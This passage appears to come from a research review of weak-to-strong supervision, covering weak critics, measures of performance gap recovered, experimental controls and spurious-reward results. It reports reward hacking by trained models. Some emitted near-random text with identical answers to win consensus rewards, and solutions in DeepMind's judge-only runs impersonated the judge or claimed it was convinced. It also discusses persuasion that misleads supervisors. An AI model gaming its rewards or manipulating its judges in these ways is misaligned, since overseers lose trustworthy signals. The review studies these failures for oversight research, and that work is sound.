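A weak model can also comment on an answer and leave the strong model to decide how to use the comments. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic didn't have to supply a solution or judge whether the answer was right.

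Whether this helps depends on how many answers the revision fixes and how many it spoils. If the strong model is right with probability p,

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × share of wrong answers fixed − p × share of right answers spoiled.

A critic therefore has to make fewer mistakes on right answers when the strong model is more accurate. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, comments that fix 18% of its wrong answers and spoil 2% of its right ones leave its accuracy unchanged.

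On 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a Qwen3 critic with 1.7 billion parameters scored 40.0% by itself. Its comments raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. When the researchers allowed two or four attempts and counted a problem as solved if any was right, the critic made no difference. On graduate-level science questions, a different critic raised a different strong model's accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0%. The gain was much larger on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

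Some of these gains may have come from the chance to revise. Jin and colleagues didn't test a strong model that criticised its own answers, or one that revised them without comments. The revised answers also took more computation, because the strong model wrote a second answer after reading its first.

Another of their tests suggests how much revision matters. For each question, the researchers picked a single comment, either the "worst" or the "best", and reused it for 16 revisions. The worst comment was one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, if one existed, and the best had turned a wrong answer into a right one.

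| At least one of 16 answers is right | IFEval | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Revision with the "worst" comment | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Revision with the "best" comment | 90.9% | 92.4% |

On IFEval, most of the improvement appeared even with the "worst" comments. This suggests the strong model mainly needed to reread the instructions, which it might have done without a critic. The quality of the comments mattered more on the science questions.

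Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to do without the critic's comments. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the critic commented on them. The researchers kept the comments that looked useful and led to a correct revision, which they needed an answer key to identify. They then trained the model to bring its word probabilities without a comment closer to its probabilities with one.

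On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The 42.7% figure therefore depends on using the test questions themselves to choose when to stop training.

The paper presents criticism as an alternative to training on a weak model's answers, but its training results compare the strong model only with itself before training. It doesn't include a strong model trained on the same weak model's answers, so the experiment can't show that criticism gets more out of a weak model than labelling does.

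Commenting may also be a different skill from checking. *Critique-RL* describes critics trained on whether their feedback improved another model's answers. Their feedback became more helpful, but they remained poor at telling good answers from bad. Such a critic could help with revisions but still give a poor reward signal.

### Supervisors that make different mistakes

Similar models make poor supervisors in both jobs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the two jobs in separate experiments, using one measure of how alike two models are:

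similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For example, two models that each get 90% of two-answer questions right would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues tested checking by having nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The markers gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

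Goel and colleagues tested labelling by training three student models on labels from four weaker models, across 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their labellers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after accounting for how much more accurate the labeller was than the untrained student. That difference in accuracy may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of similarity.

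The students also seem to have learned some of what the labeller knew. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the labeller got right but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. The students trained on weak labels answered 42% of these correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from the labeller, but chance probably explains part of it. Two separately trained copies of a model will disagree on some hard questions, and if a question has only two possible answers and one copy gets it wrong, a copy that disagrees must be right.

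If labels do pass on knowledge, they have an advantage over verdicts when the strong model never proposes the right answer. These experiments measured the judges' marks but didn't train any model on them, so they don't show how large that advantage is compared with what a checker could offer.

### What favours each job

Labels are most useful when the strong model rarely or never produces a right answer for a checker to accept. A developer might therefore start with labels and switch to checking once the strong model gives a mix of right and wrong answers.

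Checking works better than labeling when the strong model is often right and its mistakes leave evidence that the weak model can use. A program can fail a test, a quotation can be missing from its source, and a proof can contain an invalid step. Wrong answers to questions of pure recall often leave no such evidence, so a weak model that doesn't know the answer may be bad at both labeling and checking.

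The answer also depends on which model has the relevant information. If the supervisor has a document that the strong model can't see, it can put the facts straight into its labels. If only the strong model has the document, the supervisor needs to see it or at least get verified quotations from it. Debate makes most sense when the supervisor can't practically read the whole document.

When people do the supervising, the time each job takes can determine which one gets more out of them. Comparing two answers took the online workers about half as long as writing one. The advantage would be larger for a long computer program and could disappear for a one-word answer, where reading two candidates may take longer than writing the right one. Checking a long proof in ordinary language might take longer than solving the problem another way.

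The choice also depends on how hard the developer intends to train on the signal. A mediocre checker can still choose among a few answers or replace some bad labels, because each mistake does limited damage. A long reinforcement learning run needs a checker that stays reliable as the strong model adapts to it. If the developer can't measure whether the checker stays reliable, a fixed set of labels is safer, even if the best possible result is lower.

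## What does a gain over the weak supervisor show?

A student that perfectly imitated its labeller would only match the labeller's accuracy, so a student that scores higher has gone beyond the answers in its training data. A checker judges answers but gives the model none to imitate, so a model that outscores its checker may have been the better solver from the start.

Suppose a developer trains Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts about ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On their own, Pro solves 62.5% of these puzzles and Flash solves 12.5%. Suppose Pro learns nothing from the verdicts, but training on the true answers would have raised its score to 75%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (62.5 − 12.5)/(75 − 12.5) = 0.8 if the floor is Flash's score, but 0 if the floor is Pro's own starting score.

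A student can also start out ahead of its labeller. In *Trust Functions*, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before any training on weak labels, while its labeller scored 43.1%. The student could lose ten points in training and still beat its labeller by about 20 points. Beating the labeller therefore shows that the student didn't copy all of the labeller's mistakes, but we can only tell whether the labels helped by comparing the student's final score with its starting score.

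### One experiment measured from different floors

Kenton and colleagues report 45% for debate, using the peak accuracy from judge-only training (72.6%) as the floor. Debate peaked at 74.7% and training on the true answers at 77.3%, while the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The table repeats the calculation with other floors, using 66% as an estimate of the strong model's starting accuracy, which was slightly below the judge's.

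| Floor | Judge-only training recovers | Debate recovers | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solving alone (66.7%) | 56% | 76% | How far did the model surpass its supervisor? |
| Strong model before training (about 66%) | about 59% | about 77% | How much did training add? |
| Training on the judge alone (72.6%) | 0%, by definition | 45% | How much did the critic add? |

The 45% and the 76% describe the same result. The 45% is useful to a developer who already trains on a judge and is deciding whether to add a critic. The 76% is closer to the PGR in labelling experiments, which normally use the supervisor's own score as the floor. Debate's 45% is not directly comparable with a labelling study's PGR because the two measure different things.

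The untrained model scored just below the judge, so the gain is similar whichever of them is used as the baseline. Accuracy rose by almost 7 points, which is fairly good evidence that a weaker checker's verdicts can improve a model. It is less clear how much of the rise depended on the verdicts being informative, because the comparison doesn't include a run with random verdicts.

### Ceilings move too

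A PGR also depends on its ceiling, and it is unstable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. The 95% interval for debate's peak accuracy extends down to 73.7%, at which debate would recover only 23% of the gap above judge-only training. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval treats several attempts at the same problem as independent and the ceiling comes from a single training run.

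A ceiling is the score of a model trained on correct answers in one particular way, so better training or more data can raise it. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on true answers did worse on new problems. A lower ceiling makes the same weakly supervised model look better. Any extra help that model gets should also go to the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues did this on chatbot preferences, giving both models extra training on the text of the replies.

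A high PGR can mean little, as a small test by Plesner and colleagues on graduate-level science questions shows. Qwen3 8B scored 54.0% before training and peaked at 60.0% when trained with correct verdicts. When they inverted the verdicts for a random 30% of problems, it peaked at 60.3%, a PGR of 1.05. But one run of each kind, with a six-point gain from correct verdicts, is too little evidence to conclude that the wrong verdicts did no harm.

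### Could the model have improved without the supervisor?

Researchers need controls, comparison runs that leave out the weak supervisor's information, to credit a gain to that supervisor. Each control tests a different explanation for the gain.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Strong model with a better prompt | The model could already do the task, but the original prompt didn't bring this out |
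| Strong model's majority vote | Several attempts at each problem were enough |
| Training on the strong model's own answers | The model could have supplied the labels or verdicts itself |
| Random labels or verdicts | Training brings out existing habits, whatever the signal |
| Reward for format alone | The model learned to finish and present its answers |

Changing the prompt alone can make a large difference to a model's score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% compared with the default prompt. If the floor is measured with the default prompt, a training method can get credit for skill that a different prompt would have revealed.

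When the weak supervisor labels, putting a few of its labels in the student's prompt also helps, even without any training. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks, with five weakly labelled examples in each prompt. For the largest students, it worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss did better than prompting. Five examples can't teach a model much about a task, so the students must have already known most of what they needed.

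A majority vote is most important as a control when a checker chooses among many answers. If the checker picks one of 16 attempts, a fair comparison is the accuracy of the most common answer among the same 16, which requires no checker, rather than the average accuracy of one attempt. The vote can be harder to beat on easy problems than on hard ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the most common answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of problems from the 2024 AIME.

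### Training on the model's own consensus

A majority vote can also serve as the training signal. Shafayat and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching its own most common answer. They trained it separately on three collections of problems and measured its average accuracy on three other sets of competition problems. Each time, its peak accuracy was about double what it was before training. With two of the collections, the model did about as well as when it was trained on true answers. With the third, which was harder, it got about 75% as far as the model trained on true answers, then declined.

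So even if a weak checker doubled this model's accuracy, the model might have improved as much without it. To show that it contributed, a checker has to beat the peak accuracy the model reaches by training on its own consensus, or keep improving the model after that training begins to fail. After its performance declined, Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned full reward because all its attempts agreed.

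A model can learn from a consensus that is often wrong. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a hard problem and all are wrong, but only two of them agree. The consensus is wrong, yet the other eight attempts correctly get no reward, although the only answer that training reinforces is a wrong one. The share of correct verdicts can therefore be high even when the source of the verdicts can't solve the problem.

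Shafayat and colleagues also stored the untrained model's majority answers and trained on them as fixed labels. Accuracy was about as high as with a consensus that changed during training, and training was more stable. This is a useful control for labelling experiments because it uses fixed, imperfect labels without a weak model.

Tasks with two possible answers allow an even stronger control. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which searches for labels that fit together without being given any correct labels. In one version, the pretrained model first labels every question. The method then splits the questions into groups and, for each group, trains a copy of the model on the labels from the other groups and uses it to relabel the questions in that group. It also removes contradictions, such as labels that approve two incompatible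 answers. After several rounds, the labels should be easier to predict from one another.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who later compared this method with simpler ones, report that in the original experiments it was about as accurate as training on correct labels for several datasets. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It defines coherence by the probability the pretrained model assigns to a set of answers taken together, so a search for coherent labels draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

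If a student can get close to its ceiling on a task without a supervisor, a high PGR from weak labels on that task is little evidence that the labels helped. A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, and its own consensus can't correct an error that it makes consistently. A weak supervisor with independent knowledge might correct it, so tasks where the strong model is consistently wrong are a better test of what supervision adds.

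### Rewards with no information in them

Random rewards can raise some models' scores almost as much as true rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. In the last column, the floor is the model's score before this training, and the ceiling is its score after training on true answers.

| Reward | Gain in points | Share of the gap recovered |
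|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 74% |
| Correct format only | 13.8 | 47% |
| Matching an incorrect label | 24.1 | 83% |
| Matching the majority answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 | 100% |

A checker that recovered 70% of this gap would have done worse than random rewards. The table already uses the strong model's own score as the floor, so that choice of floor isn't enough to reveal this.

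The effect depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that the rewards that worked for Qwen often failed for Llama 3 and OLMo2. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in computer code without running it, and training increased the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were uninformative. The gains were also much smaller on newer problems, and Gupta and Joshi note that they largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

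Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but the rule stops some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones. Tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely, which raises the model's score if its usual way of working is a good one.

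Chen and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they found that clipping made the model more confident, but that confidence alone didn't improve its answers. They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because it writes fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance. A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

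Memorised problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two saved versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from early in the next stage, which used more task-focused data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. The difference must therefore come from what each version had already learned.

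Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The prompts contained no real problems, so training had apparently made the model better at using skills it already had.

### Were the wrong labels really wrong?

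In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) challenged the result for incorrect labels. They checked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 16.4% were right, because some problems had several valid answers and the original comparison had missed answers in an equivalent form.

Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model again on only the wrong labels. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It still beat the untrained model when each had a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems when each had several attempts per problem. A developer who compared it with the untrained model only on single attempts would have concluded that entirely wrong labels had improved the model.

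Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers as labels, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This doesn't contradict the gain from random rewards, because a random verdict can reward anything the model writes, including its usual careful work. With random labels, the model is rewarded only in the rare case that its answer matches an arbitrary number, which probably teaches it to guess. A checking experiment therefore needs random verdicts as its control, and a labelling experiment needs labels taken from other questions.

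Gupta and Joshi think the cause of the gains from random rewards is unsettled. They recommend including random and format-only rewards, testing more than one model family, and using problems published after the model's training data ends.

This makes some earlier results harder to interpret. Shafayat and colleagues trained the same Qwen model that improves with random rewards, so it isn't clear how much the model's consensus contributed to its gain. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, the model gained 10 points on MATH from a weak teacher's wrong solutions alone. Cai and colleagues' language-model judge improved two Qwen maths models but made a Llama model worse. They didn't test random verdicts for comparison, so the Qwen gains are weak evidence that the judge's verdicts were informative.

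### Where correct answers enter the experiment

Many experiments on weak supervision use correct answers well before the final test. In Burns and colleagues' design, the weak model first trains on correct answers, but a developer who had those answers could train the strong model on them directly. That would probably bring the strong model close to the ceiling and make the weak labels unnecessary. The design makes sense as a simulation of a supervisor whose knowledge nobody can turn into correct labels, but it doesn't show that training a weak model first is a good use of correct labels.

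Researchers also use correct answers when they decide which methods to keep. Burns and colleagues measured true performance many times while developing their methods. To limit the resulting bias, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

The true answers can also affect the result through the choice of when to stop training. DeepMind's accuracies are the peaks of each run, which Kenton and colleagues found using the true answers. The PGR at the peak is therefore a best case for training on the judge alone. It also understates the advantage of debate, because accuracy with debate stayed near its peak.

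This choice mattered in the results of Plesner and colleagues, where the model that learned from the 4-billion-parameter judge had recovered 53% of the gap at its best point but only 42% by the end of training. The ceiling can also depend on when training stops. With real test results, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.658 at its best and 0.505 at the end. One run with 10% noise ended at 0.542, so a comparison of final scores would put the noisy run above its ceiling.

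A similar problem arises when researchers report the best of many runs. Mao and colleagues' 68.5% was the highest final accuracy among 32 runs, and identifying that run required knowing the right answers. This was reasonable because they wanted to find out what a model could reach, but a developer with only random rewards couldn't have known which run to keep.

Researchers can also use an answer key to choose which of the supervisor's outputs the strong model learns from. Jin and colleagues kept a weak critic's comment only if the revised answer was correct. The natural control is to train the strong model without a critic, on only those of its own answers that match the same key. Until someone runs that comparison, the gain could come from the answer key rather than the comments.

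Using some correct answers is fine if every method gets the same ones. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of one collection, about 170 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training on consensus. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time as accuracy on these problems. Many developers could afford to have experts solve 170 problems, so this use of correct answers is realistic, unlike labelling the whole collection.

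### From weak models to people

Gains over a weak model may overstate what people could achieve as supervisors. When the supervisor provides labels, the gain depends on the student not copying its supervisor's mistakes, and human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. A student could learn to predict what a person would answer instead of what is true. Training on enough human labels would favour this strategy, because it also fits the labels the person got wrong.

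The random-reward experiments support Burns and colleagues' warning that superhuman skills may be harder to bring out. The skills that needed almost no supervision in those experiments were ones that people have demonstrated many times in the training data. Weak labels that are enough to identify a familiar task might not be enough to identify an unfamiliar one.

When a weak supervisor checks answers, the main concern is persuasion. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but factually flawed answers. They also expect persuasive or flattering arguments to cause more trouble on subjective questions than in mathematics, where a definite answer limits how far a model can mislead the supervisor.

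But people may be harder to fool than AI judges in some ways. Many solutions in DeepMind's judge-only runs contained text that impersonated the judge or announced that the judge was convinced. A person would probably notice this immediately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people benefited from arguments that didn't help AI judges. How quickly a model learns to exploit an AI judge may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly it would learn to exploit a person.

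People also can't give nearly as many verdicts. DeepMind's judge voted eight times on every solution throughout training, which would be impractical for human experts. Developers usually collect fewer human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. The strong model can then exploit the reward model's mistakes, even if the people who supplied the judgements wouldn't have made them.
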